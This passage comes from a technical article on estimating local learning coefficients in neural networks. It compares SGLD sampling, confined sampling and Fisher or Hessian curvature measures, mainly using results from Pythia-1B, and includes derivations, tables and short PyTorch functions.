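- No tensor (a weight matrix or bias vector) moves by more than half its root-mean-square size.

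The first three conditions apply both to closing brackets and to all positions in the text. They must also hold when the displacement is halved and quartered, which excludes draws that reach a good setting only by crossing a bad one. The team chose the thresholds by judgement, but fixed them before comparing any geometric trajectories with the circuit.

None of the 48 chains ended inside this region at $\gamma = 100$, at any temperature and step size the team used, but all 48 did at $\gamma = 10^6$.

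To test how large a displacement the model tolerates, the team drew 256 random displacements at each of eight radii for each of 33 components at all 154 checkpoints. A radius of 0.1 moves the weights by about a tenth of their tensor's root-mean-square size at the last checkpoint. The second column below counts the component–checkpoint pairs for which every draw was inside the region. For the last column, the team took the largest KL divergence at closing brackets among each pair's draws, then the median over pairs.

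| Radius | Pairs with all 256 draws inside | Largest KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.0011 |
| 0.15 | 69.2% | 0.0024 |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 0.0044 |
| 0.4 | 17.9% | 0.0187 |

Requiring all 256 draws to pass is strict. Even at a radius of 0.4, the median pair had 85.5% of its draws inside. But the chains at $\gamma = 100$ moved the weights by at least seven times that radius.

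These radii apply to one component at a time. If all 144 components moved by 0.1 at once and each added 0.0011 nats, the total would be 0.16 nats, eight times the limit. The effects may not be additive, but a radius that is safe for one attention head can be too large for the whole model.

### Do the confined estimates find the components that matter?

Samples near the checkpoint are useful only if they reveal something about the model. Ji and colleagues therefore compared each component's LLC estimate at the last checkpoint with the effect of removing that component. They measured the effect by setting the component's output to zero and computing the KL divergence from the intact model.

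They replaced SGLD with an exact method called preconditioned Crank–Nicolson sampling. Each proposal multiplies the current displacement $u$ by a constant and adds fresh noise,

$$u' = \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u + a\,r\,\xi,$$

where $r$ is the radius and $\xi$ contains one standard normal number per weight. The constants are chosen to keep the spread at $r$ when the loss has no effect, whatever the number of weights. The program then evaluates the loss on the whole batch of 128 strings and rejects some of the proposals that raise it. The team used $a = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$, with an inverse temperature of 1,000. The narrow radius keeps the draws close, without a hard boundary.

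This design avoids two weaknesses of the SGLD runs. The loss is the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum and the estimate can't be negative. The four chains start from separate random points, so their agreement is better evidence of convergence than agreement between SGLD chains, which all start at the checkpoint. All 288 runs, one per component on each of two kinds of input, passed the team's convergence tests.

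On the synthetic bracket strings, the LLC estimates and the removal effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.64, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The correlation was 0.80 among the 16 MLP blocks and 0.51 among the 128 attention heads, so the overall result reflects more than a general difference between heads and MLPs. However, a simple curvature measure ranked the components almost identically to the LLC estimates (a correlation of 0.997).

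On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads it was $-0.18$. The natural batch has only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic batch for this test, and the team had not identified the circuit on natural text. The correlation was still only 0.19 when they reduced each component's output by 1% instead of removing it, so the mismatch between removing a component and measuring small changes doesn't seem to explain the low correlation.

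The low correlation for natural text is also partly a result of how the researchers measured distance. The main test scaled each displacement to the size of the tensor. When they instead moved every weight on the same absolute scale, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. This changed both the size of the displacements and their distribution across tensors, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

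Confinement also did not make it possible to sample reliably at temperatures where the loss would strongly shape the draws. In a separate test of seven components at six checkpoints, failures were concentrated at inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above, where steep directions forced small steps and the other directions mixed slowly. Some MLP runs also failed at the largest radius, 0.4, because the draws left the allowed region. At inverse temperatures of 10,000 and below, with radii of up to 0.15, the draws stayed close to the prior. The successful confined estimates therefore mostly measure how much random nearby changes disturb the model.

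All of this evidence comes from one model and one synthetic task. The SGLD audit didn't test any localization strength $\gamma$ between 100 and 1,000,000, a range that includes the 7,000 used for Pythia-2.8B and the 50,000 used for the Gemma reward model. With typical weights of 0.02, a $\gamma$ of 50,000 would allow a displacement of about 0.22 times their size. At a radius close to that, about half of the Pythia-1B pairs had every draw inside. The audit is a good reason to check the Pythia-2.8B and Gemma runs, but it doesn't show that they failed.

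### Useful signal from distant samples

Researchers who sample more widely could reply that an estimate may be useful even when it doesn't describe the area close to the trained weights. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) found a close linear relationship between LLC estimates and how far Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters can be compressed, though they acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to the settings and probably differ from the true values. Wang and colleagues used sampled susceptibilities to reweight the Gemma reward model's training data, and the retrained model was less biased.

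The Pythia-1B study itself contains some evidence for this view. During training, the model's internal activations come to encode the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket. The SGLD estimates rose along with this feature, with a correlation of 0.46 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. None of the team's local measurements tracked the feature. The SGLD estimates also ranked all eight first-layer heads among the top 23 components, and removing those heads together halved the model's preference for the correct bracket.

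But estimates from distant samples can also reflect something much simpler, such as the checkpoint's ordinary loss. The full-model SGLD estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of that loss. The sampled models were so badly damaged that their loss was roughly 9 to 10 nats at most checkpoints. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from this nearly constant number, so much of the resulting curve is the training loss curve turned upside down.

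Weight size is another possible explanation. The same amount of noise disrupts small weights more than large ones, so an estimate can change over training because the weights have grown. Adding weight size to the controls lowered the correlation with the bracket feature from 0.61 to 0.46, and on the version with two kinds of bracket it fell to 0.24. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the estimate had a correlation of only 0.02 with changes in the feature. The estimates followed the feature's long-term rise but did not show when it developed.

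A wide sample may still measure the loss at a certain distance from the checkpoint, but that distance has to be reported with the result. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a test that varied only the sampler settings and kept the model fixed. The LLC estimate changed linearly with the logarithm of $\gamma$ at several step sizes. Because the estimates depended largely on $\gamma$, a report that gives one of them as the model's LLC should also state the value of $\gamma$.

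A direct test would use three sets of draws for the same task: ordinary SGLD draws, noise-only draws with the same spread, and draws confined to the region where predictions hardly change. For the reward model, researchers could compute new training weights from each set, retrain, and compare the remaining bias. If noise-only draws worked equally well, random perturbations could replace the sampler and save compute. If SGLD draws outside the region worked better than both other sets, that would be good evidence that the loss farther out contains useful information. Ji and colleagues ran noise-only chains for their 24 cases but compared displacement and loss, not how well those chains tracked the bracket feature.

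### Checks for a new measurement

A researcher can make four checks before interpreting an estimate. Making them at both an early and a late checkpoint is preferable, because the same noise is larger relative to the weights when the weights are small.

1. Measure the displacement of each tensor relative to its root-mean-square size. An average over the whole model can hide one small matrix that has moved several times its own size. In Pythia-1B, a radius of 0.05 was nearly always safe for a single component. Other models need their own test.
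2. Compare the draws' predictions with the checkpoint's, on the sampling data and on other text. The KL divergence is better than the loss for this purpose, because the loss can stay the same or improve while the predictions change. The limit of 0.02 nats is a reasonable starting point.
3. Compare several chains, from different starting points if possible. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* suggests four to eight, and recommends judging them by effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. For their Pythia-1B rankings, Ji and colleagues required at least 400 effective draws and an $\hat R$ below 1.01. This statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation inside each one, and is close to 1 when they agree. Furman and Lau also looked at acceptance rates from MALA's test, where a group of unusually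 low rates hinted at unstable chains.
4. Repeat the run without the loss gradient, using the same random numbers, and compute the same estimate. If the estimates and the ranking of components barely change, the result comes from random perturbation. It may still be useful, but the researcher shouldn't describe it as an average over a posterior that the loss has shaped.

The first two checks need only a copy of the original weights and the checkpoint's log-probabilities on a fixed batch of text. This Python function computes both for one draw:

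```python
import torch

@torch.no_grad()
def check_draw(model, original, tokens, original_logp):
    moved = {}
    for name, w in model.named_parameters():
        w0 = original[name]
        if w0.dim() < 2:          # skip biases and normalization weights
            continue
        moved[name] = ((w - w0).norm() / w0.norm()).item()
    logp = model(tokens).logits.float().log_softmax(-1)
    kl = (original_logp.exp() * (original_logp - logp)).sum(-1).mean()
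    return moved, kl.item()
```

The function skips bias vectors because many start at or near zero, which makes their relative displacement meaningless, but the KL divergence still includes the effect of moving the biases. Running the function at intervals along the chain, as well as at the end, shows whether the draws have settled at a fixed distance from the trained weights or are still moving away.

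## Replacing sampling with curvature

LLC estimates near the trained weights of Pythia-1B put the components in almost exactly the same order as a simple curvature measure did. If that is true in general, researchers could compute the curvature directly and avoid the sampler's step sizes, burn-in and convergence checks.

The curvature of the loss at a checkpoint is described by a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. The Fisher information matrix is also a Hessian, but of the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the model with changed weights. The checkpoint is always a minimum of this divergence, so the Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The Hessian of the loss can have them at a checkpoint from mid-training. The two matrices agree when the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones.

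Researchers reduce either matrix to a single number in several ways. In the table, $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues, meaning the curvatures along perpendicular directions.

| Quantity | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Sum of all $\mu_i$ | How many directions share the curvature |
| Largest eigenvalue | Curvature of the steepest direction | All other directions |
| Rank | Number of nonzero $\mu_i$ | How steep each direction is |
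| Effective number of determined parameters | $\sum_i n\beta\mu_i/(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)$ | Everything beyond second derivatives |

The last quantity, which David MacKay introduced in 1992, is twice the LLC estimate that perfect sampling would give for a quadratic loss.

### Computing curvature without the matrix

An attention head in Pythia-1B has 2,097,920 weights, so its Hessian $H$ has 4.4 trillion entries and would fill 17.6 terabytes at four bytes each. The Hessian of one MLP block would fill 4.5 petabytes. But all the quantities in the table can be estimated from products of the Hessian with a vector, $Hv$, which can be computed without constructing the matrix. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$. A program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $v$, and differentiates the result. This gives the exact product using a small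 multiple of the compute needed for one gradient.

Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace of $H$ from such products. It draws a vector $v$ whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and computes $v^\top Hv$. Each diagonal entry of $H$ counts exactly once, because $v_i^2 = 1$, and the off-diagonal terms average to zero. For the matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, the vector $(1, 1)$ gives 7 and $(1, -1)$ gives 3, which average to the trace, 5.

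Vectors with normally distributed entries also work. With 64 of them, the standard error is about 0.6% of the trace if 1,000 directions share the curvature equally, but 18% if one direction has all of it. Wang and colleagues used 50 vectors and 100 data samples for their small transformer. Changing these numbers mainly affected the noise, whereas the LLC estimates needed careful tuning.

This function estimates the Fisher trace for a chosen list of weight tensors:

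```python
import torch

def fisher_trace(model, params, tokens, n_vectors=64):
    logp = model(tokens).logits.float().log_softmax(-1)
    ref = logp.detach()
    kl = (ref.exp() * (ref - logp)).sum(-1).mean()
    grads = torch.autograd.grad(kl, params, create_graph=True)
    total = 0.0
    for _ in range(n_vectors):
        v = [torch.randint_like(p, 2) * 2 - 1 for p in params]
        dot = sum((g * x).sum() for g, x in zip(grads, v))
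        Fv = torch.autograd.grad(dot, params, retain_graph=True)
        total += sum((f * x).sum() for f, x in zip(Fv, v)).item()
    return total / n_vectors
```

Some fast attention kernels don't support second derivatives, so the model may need a slower implementation for this calculation.

To find the largest eigenvalue, one multiplies a random vector by the matrix repeatedly, rescaling it after each product. If the largest eigenvalue is twice the next, ten products shrink the vector's other components about a thousandfold relative to its component in the steepest direction. The largest eigenvalue also sets the largest stable step size when sampling with plain SGLD.

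The effective number depends on the whole spectrum, and stochastic Lanczos quadrature can estimate it. The method starts from a random vector and multiplies it by the matrix repeatedly, removing from each new vector the parts that lie along earlier ones. After $m$ products, a small $m \times m$ matrix describes how the large one acts on these vectors. Each eigenvalue $\theta_j$ of the small matrix gets a weight $w_j$, which measures how much of the starting vector lies along the corresponding direction. Any sum over the $d$ true eigenvalues is then approximately

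$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(\mu_i) \approx d\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,f(\theta_j),$$

averaged over several starting vectors. Since $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ appear only in $f$, a researcher can compute the estimate at every temperature and localization strength from one set of products.

Ji and colleagues used four starting vectors and 32 products per vector for each component at each Pythia-1B checkpoint. On a two-layer transformer small enough for an exact calculation, the method reproduced the true sums to within rounding error.

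### Where curvature gives the wrong answer

The losses $x^4$ and $x^6$ both have a second derivative of zero at their minimum, so every quantity in the table is zero for both. But the volume law gives $x^4$ an LLC of $1/4$ and $x^6$ an LLC of $1/6$.

Curvature can also change while the LLC stays the same. For example, a steeper quadratic loss has a larger trace but the same LLC. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin.

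At a minimum, the Hessian still limits the LLC. Suppose the Hessian has rank $k$ in $d$ dimensions. For an analytic loss, a smooth change of variables turns the excess loss into

$$L - L(w^*) = u_1^2 + \dots + u_k^2 + g(v),$$

where $v$ contains the other $d-k$ coordinates and $g$ has no terms below third order. The change of variables preserves the LLC. Because $u$ and $v$ appear in separate terms, the total weight $Z(t)$ is a product of two factors and their exponents add, so $\lambda = k/2 + \lambda_g$.

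The lower bound follows because $\lambda_g$ cannot be negative. For the upper bound, note that $g$ can't be negative near a minimum. A third-order term changes sign when $v$ becomes $-v$, so it would make $g$ negative on one side, and $g$ therefore has no such term. This means that $g(v) \le C\lVert v\rVert^4$ near the minimum for some constant $C$. The settings with $g < \epsilon$ then include a ball of radius $(\epsilon/C)^{1/4}$, whose volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{(d-k)/4}$. The true volume can't shrink faster than that, so $\lambda_g \le (d-k)/4$, and

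$$\frac{k}{2} \le \lambda \le \frac{k}{2} + \frac{d-k}{4}.$$

The LLC equals the lower bound if the loss is flat in every direction where the Hessian has zero curvature, and the upper bound if the loss grows as the fourth power of distance in those directions. For a large component, the bounds are too far apart to be useful. If the Hessian of a Pythia-1B attention head had rank 1,000, for example, the head's LLC could be anywhere from 500 to 524,730.

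Ji and colleagues prove that the lower bound is exact when the derivative of the model's predictions with respect to the weights has the same rank throughout a neighbourhood of the checkpoint. Restricting the weights can break this condition. For example, the loss $(y + x^2)^2$ has rank 1 and an LLC of $1/2$, but holding $y$ at zero leaves $x^4$, which has rank 0 and an LLC of $1/4$.

Their example of redundancy is a more serious problem for curvature. Suppose the output is $a + b - ab$ and the weights $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. If $u$ and $v$ are the weights' offsets from 1, the squared error is $u^2v^2$. Its Hessian at the checkpoint is zero, although the LLC is $1/2$ and the two weights together produce the entire output.

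### Numerical rank and the units of the weights

Even the rank is hard to measure in a trained network. Computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff and count the eigenvalues above it. Ji and colleagues found no clear gap between large and negligible eigenvalues in Pythia-1B, so no cutoff is clearly right, and the choice strongly affects the result. They express localization as a radius $r = 1/\sqrt\gamma$, which makes the cutoff $1/(n\beta r^2)$. Lowering the cutoff from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ multiplied the quadratic LLC estimate, which is half the measured rank, by about 16, and the estimate grew even faster below $10^{-6}$.

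The Hessian trace needs no cutoff, but it depends on how the weights are scaled. The network $y = w_2w_1x$ with loss $\tfrac12(w_2w_1 - 1)^2$ computes the same function at $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. The trace is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second, while the LLC is $1/2$ at both.

This also affects measurements over training, because weights grow. Ji and colleagues use units based on the weights' size at the last checkpoint, and in those units half the Fisher trace of the third layer's MLP block falls from 2.80 at step 0 to 0.51 at the end. In units based on the weights' size at each checkpoint, it rises from 0.125 to 0.51. The first measures how sensitive the predictions are to a given absolute change in the weights, and the second to a given percentage change. Anyone reporting a rising or falling trace therefore has to state which units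 they used.

### Comparisons in small transformers

Wang and colleagues computed the Hessian trace throughout the training of their 3-million-parameter transformer. The whole-model curve showed the boundaries between the first and second stages and between the third and fourth. It did not separate the second stage from the third, in which the LLC estimate fell. After the fourth stage, the LLC estimate mostly stopped rising while the trace kept climbing.

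For individual heads, the trace partly separated the functional groups, but one of the two induction heads had a curve much like those of the heads that store word sequences, and several heads had noisy plateaus where the LLC curves had clear peaks. On code, the traces were too noisy to interpret, possibly because of a fault in the method, since some earlier runs with less compute were less noisy. The Fisher trace largely agreed with the Hessian trace but was even noisier. The rank was hard to estimate and did not clearly follow the model's development.

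Hoogland and colleagues report a similar result for a transformer with about 50,000 parameters trained on linear regression problems. The LLC estimate showed clear stage boundaries, but the Hessian statistics did not.

These tests somewhat favour the LLC, because the researchers used plateaus in its curve to define the stages. A curvature measure could miss one of these boundaries and still track some other real change. The comparison of head types is fairer, since Wang and colleagues classified the heads by behaviour.

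A difference between the LLC estimate and the trace also doesn't show that sampling found anything beyond curvature. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic and $n\beta/\gamma = 10$. If the curvature of one direction rises from 10 to 100, the trace rises by 90, but the direction's contribution to the LLC estimate rises only from 0.495 to 0.4995. So the two curves can have different shapes even though second derivatives determine both. Isolating what sampling adds requires comparing the estimate with the value calculated from the quadratic approximation to the loss at the same $n\beta$ and $\gamma$.

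### Curvature and causal effects in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues made that comparison for Pythia-1B's bracket-matching task. They also tested whether curvature shows which components matter, by comparing each component's curvature over training with the effect of removing it. Their main test correlated changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for loss, weight size and training step.

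For the Fisher trace, the median correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the 144 components. To find out how much of this correlation was specific to each component, the team paired each component's curvature with the removal effects of other components. The "count" in the next table is the quadratic LLC estimate at $n\beta r^2 = 10^6$, which is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above $10^{-6}$. "Output curvature" is the second derivative of the KL divergence as the component's whole output is scaled up or down. The correlations for the count and the output curvature also control for the trace.

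| Curvature measure | Component's own removal effect | Median effect over all components | Effect of a random other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Output curvature | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A component's Fisher trace tracked the effect of removing a typical component about as well as it tracked the effect of removing that component itself. The trace could help identify when causal effects are changing across the model, but it is weak evidence about any one component.

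Output curvature is much more specific, but a correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because removing a component scales its output to zero and output curvature measures the effect of scaling the same output slightly. It takes little compute and can substitute for removal, but not for the LLC, because it covers only one direction.

The count is also specific to the component, but it failed inside the bracket circuit, where the team most wanted it to work. Its correlation with the removal effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. The team thinks this is because circuit components grow stronger along directions the data already constrain. Suppose a model's output is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean $s\theta$, and the trained value of the weight $\theta$ is 1. Setting $\theta$ to zero changes the predictions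 by $s^2/2$ nats, and the Fisher trace is $s^2$, so both grow with $s$. The LLC is $1/2$ for every nonzero $s$, because only one direction is constrained. Even a perfect LLC measurement could therefore miss a component becoming more important.

The trace can miss the joint importance of redundant heads. Pythia-1B's eight first-layer heads are partly redundant. Changes in the sum of their traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual removal effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing them together.

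A change in a component's curvature may come from other parts of the network. The team built hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints and divided each change in the Fisher trace among the parts of the network. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, the layers before it for 35%, and the rest of the model, mainly later layers, for 44%. Late in training, the traces rose because the components' inputs had changed, while changes in their own weights usually lowered the traces. When $n\beta$ is low, a component's LLC estimate is nearly proportional to its Fisher trace, so a rising estimate for one attention head could come from changes elsewhere in the network.

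### How much the loss departs from a quadratic

Random displacements can separate the quadratic part of the loss from the rest. Averaging the KL divergence $K$ over a displacement and its opposite cancels all odd-order terms, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = r^2A + r^4B + \dots,$$

where $A$ is half the Fisher trace and $B$ is the average fourth-order term. Halving the radius divides the first term by 4 and the second by 16. Subtracting four times the average at $r/2$ from the average at $r$ therefore cancels $A$ and leaves $\tfrac34 r^4B$.

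In Pythia-1B, the average divergence under random displacements differed from its quadratic part by a median of 0.04% at a radius of 0.025, 0.65% at 0.1 and 9.8% at 0.4. At a high inverse temperature, however, the loss confines the draws in steep directions, so Ji and colleagues also drew from the distribution that a quadratic loss with the measured Fisher matrix would produce, with six draws per setting for 33 components at 28 checkpoints. At $n\beta r^2 = 10^4$ ($\tau r^2$ in their notation), the correction for the nonquadratic part of the loss was 0.032% of the LLC estimate, and it was below 0.33% in nine cases out of ten.

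The radius in that test was only 0.0125. At $n\beta r^2 = 10^3$, where the team used two radii, doubling the radius raised the correction from 0.019% to 0.076%. If the correction kept quadrupling with each doubling, it would reach about 2% at a radius of 0.1 for $n\beta r^2 = 10^4$. The 0.032% correction shows that the loss is very nearly quadratic close to the checkpoint, but most of the region that preserves the model's predictions may lie farther out.

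Direct sampling of seven components at six checkpoints showed larger departures from the quadratic approximation. At a radius of 0.05 and $n\beta = 1{,}000$, the LLC estimate was within 1.2% of its quadratic value for every component and checkpoint. At 0.15, the difference for the first layer's MLP block rose from $-2.1\%$ at the start of training to $+8.6\%$ at step 2,000, then fell to $+0.8\%$ at the end. The difference for the third layer's MLP block reached 44% at a radius of 0.4, but at that radius the MLP samples left the region where predictions hardly change.

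### Is curvature enough?

The case for curvature is strong as long as the draws stay close to the checkpoint. In the settings where samplers passed their convergence tests, the quadratic calculation reproduced nearly all of the LLC estimate, without a chain to tune or check. The part it missed was also little help in understanding what components do. The fourth-order coefficient $B$ changed in almost the same way over training in every component, and its changes had a correlation of only $-0.07$ with changes in the removal effects.

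The opposing argument is that these tests were too local to detect the degeneracy that singular learning theory describes. The measured values are consistent with this, since a tiny correction is compatible with many singular directions. One late attention head has $A = 0.050$ and $B = 0.037$ at the last checkpoint. If all of $B$ came from 1,000 directions in which the loss rises purely as a fourth power, those directions would add 250 to the theoretical LLC. At a radius of 0.0125 and $n\beta r^2 = 10^4$, however, they would add only $n\beta r^4B \approx 0.06$ to an estimate of roughly 140, or about 0.04%, which is close to the correction the team found.

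Detecting these directions would take a wider radius and a much higher inverse temperature. At a radius of 0.1, the loss would begin to confine the draws along them when $n\beta$ is around $8 \times 10^8$, but the team's chains were already unreliable at $10^5$. This limitation gives sampling no advantage, because an LLC estimate from a chain that can't reach those inverse temperatures misses the same directions.

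Ordinary SGLD's estimates do reflect something beyond curvature. They had a correlation of 0.50 with $B$ after controlling for the Fisher trace, and a correlation of $-0.07$ with the trace itself. But this nonquadratic part describes the loss much farther from the trained network, around the badly damaged networks that SGLD reached.

The Fisher spectrum is therefore the better first measurement for comparing components near the trained weights, at least on the evidence from Pythia-1B. A researcher who also samples should compute the quadratic value on the same draws and report the difference. If the difference is within the sampling error, sampling has added nothing to the curvature calculation.

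## Reading estimates from checkpoints that are not minima

The Fisher matrix describes a function that always has its minimum at the checkpoint, but the training loss usually has no minimum there. Developers stop training a language model after a planned number of tokens, often while the loss is still slowly falling. Some small step from even the final weights would then lower the loss, and the slope is steeper at earlier checkpoints.

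The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum. If the checkpoint is on a slope, the settings with $L(w) - L(w^*) < \epsilon$ include everything just downhill of it, which is about half of a small ball, however small the tolerance $\epsilon$ is. Their volume does not shrink to zero with $\epsilon$, so the exponent is 0. If we count only settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the checkpoint's in either direction, they form a slab with thickness proportional to $\epsilon$, and the exponent is 1. Each value is the same for every model with a nonzero slope, so neither is useful as a measure of complexity.

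### What the estimator returns on a slope

The estimator still returns a number at such a checkpoint. Take a single weight $u$ with loss $L(u) = \tfrac12(u-b)^2$ and a checkpoint at $u = 0$, so that the minimum is a distance $b$ away. The localized posterior is

$$p(u) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\beta}{2}(u-b)^2 - \frac{\gamma}{2}u^2\right).$$

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with variance $1/(n\beta+\gamma)$ and mean $n\beta b/(n\beta+\gamma)$. The mean misses the minimum by $\gamma b/(n\beta+\gamma)$. The average loss is half the variance plus half the square of that distance. Subtracting the checkpoint's loss, $\tfrac12b^2$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

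$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta}{2(n\beta+\gamma)} - \frac{n\beta\,b^2}{2}\left[1 - \frac{\gamma^2}{(n\beta+\gamma)^2}\right].$$

The first term is the estimate at a minimum, and the second comes from the decrease in loss as the chain moves downhill. For $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, the estimate is $0.495 - 49.995\,b^2$. It is 0.495 at $b = 0$, 0.370 at $b = 0.05$ and $-12.0$ at $b = 0.5$, and it changes sign near $b = 0.1$. The LLC at the minimum is 0.5 in every case.

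A negative estimate shows that something is wrong, but 0.370 looks normal, and a researcher who assumed the checkpoint was a minimum would infer a curvature of 0.028 instead of 1. In a network, the total can also stay positive despite a large negative contribution from one direction. If 99 directions like this one are at their minimum and another has $b = 0.5$, the total is 37.0, about a quarter below the 49.5 it would be if all 100 were at their minimum.

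The start of a chain shows when the slope matters. If the checkpoint's gradient is $g$ and its Hessian is $H$, the first SGLD step changes the loss on average by

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}H - n\beta\lVert g\rVert^2\right)$$

to first order in $\eta$. The noise raises the loss in proportion to the total curvature, and the gradient lowers it. In the example, the two balance at $b = 0.1$. A large network has many curved directions, so the noise can win even on a fairly steep slope, which may be why estimates during training are often positive. Researchers can compute both terms before sampling. The squared length of one minibatch gradient overestimates $\lVert g\rVert^2$ because it includes noise, but the dot product of gradients from two independent minibatches is correct on average.

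A checkpoint with zero gradient may still be a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. With the same settings, a direction with curvature $-0.005$ contributes $-0.5$ to the estimate. At a curvature of $-0.01$ or below, the pull is too weak to hold the chain, which drifts away until the shape of the loss changes.

### What each remedy changes

The table applies four remedies to the example with $b = 0.5$, where the uncorrected estimate is $-12.0$.

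| Remedy | Estimate | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $\gamma$ from 1 to 10,000 | $-0.24$ | The region sampled |
| Subtract the loss at the minimum | 0.496 | The baseline |
| Train to the minimum before sampling | 0.495 | The model measured |
| Use the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions | 0.495 | The function measured |

Stronger localization shrinks this negative estimate but never makes it positive, because the pull weakens the positive and negative terms together. Localization works better when the slope lies along a direction of low curvature and the positive contributions come from directions of high curvature. With $n\beta = 100$, a direction with a constant slope of 0.1 and no curvature contributes $-100$ at $\gamma = 1$ but only $-1$ at $\gamma = 100$. Over the same change in $\gamma$, the contribution from a direction at its minimum with curvature 10 falls only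 from 0.500 to 0.455.

Lau and colleagues mention a larger $\gamma$, smaller steps and shorter chains as ways to avoid negative estimates, but warn that a large $\gamma$ can outweigh the loss and that short chains may explore too little. For chains that move into a lower-loss region, they recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps with longer chains. However, a longer chain also has more time to reach lower loss, and their advice is based mainly on deep linear networks.

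Subtracting the lowest loss the chain finds works well with one weight, because the chain soon passes close to the minimum, but not with many weights. Suppose 1,000 directions have curvature 1 and $n\beta = 100$. The draws' loss then averages about 5 above the minimum, and the lowest of 1,000 independent draws is only about 0.7 below that average. Using that lowest loss as the baseline gives an estimate of about 70 instead of 500. Discarding every chain that falls below the checkpoint's loss is no better, because it keeps only chains that happened to give positive estimates.

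Training briefly to a nearby minimum restores the condition the theory requires, but the estimate then describes the new weights, not the original checkpoint. This is reasonable near the end of training if the predictions hardly change. Early in training there may be no minimum nearby, and further descent just continues training. Two neighbouring checkpoints could also end up at the same minimum, which would erase the difference the researcher wanted to measure. Researchers should report how far the weights moved and the KL divergence between the old and new predictions alongside the estimate.

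Sampling only some weights removes the slope along all the others but leaves any slope along the sampled ones. For the loss $\tfrac12(u+v-b)^2$ at $u = v = 0$, fixing $v$ leaves $\tfrac12(u-b)^2$, whose slope at $u = 0$ is still $-b$. Restricting the weights also means estimating a component's coefficient instead of the whole model's.

Replacing the loss by the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, which is why Ji and colleagues used it for Pythia-1B. Let $p_0$ be the checkpoint's predictions, $p_u$ those after a displacement $u$, and $q$ the true probabilities. The excess loss and the divergence $K(u)$ differ by

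$$L(u) - L(0) - K(u) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \big(q(y\mid x) - p_0(y\mid x)\big)\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_u(y\mid x)}.$$

The difference vanishes if the model's predictions are correct. Otherwise, the KL version does not use the correct answers and measures how tightly the weights are constrained if the model is to keep its current predictions. It is the LLC the checkpoint would have on data labelled by the model itself. A model can therefore have a high value while its predictions are wrong, and we can't use the value in the free-energy formula to find which solution has the lowest free energy on the real data.

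### Is the number a valid LLC?

Most published LLC curves use the ordinary loss at every checkpoint. It takes different evidence to show that such an estimate is a valid LLC, that it is a reproducible statistic, and that its changes mark real changes in the model.

The evidence that LLC estimates are valid comes from weights at or near a minimum. The estimates agree with exact values in deep linear networks, which shows that the estimator works despite the small errors of ordinary optimization, but not that it works halfway through training.

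Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing a full training run in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their small autoencoder compresses six inputs into two dimensions and tries to reconstruct them. At many of its critical points, where the gradient is zero, the weight vectors form a regular polygon. The exact LLC is known for some of these points (7 for the standard pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon). The researchers followed 400 training runs, which spent long periods near such points, and estimated the LLC along the way. The estimates were higher at less degenerate critical points, as they should be, but were negative at the most degenerate ones without further tuning. A true LLC can't be negative, so the experiment supports the order of the estimates but not their values. It also provides little evidence about estimates from the steep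 parts of a run between plateaus.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not minima, and find it surprising that the estimator works far from a minimum. Their estimates were stable when localization was strong enough, and they cite Chen and colleagues as precedent. They suggest that the estimate may be the LLC of a different function that changes during training and has a critical point at the current weights, but they leave the theory as an open problem.

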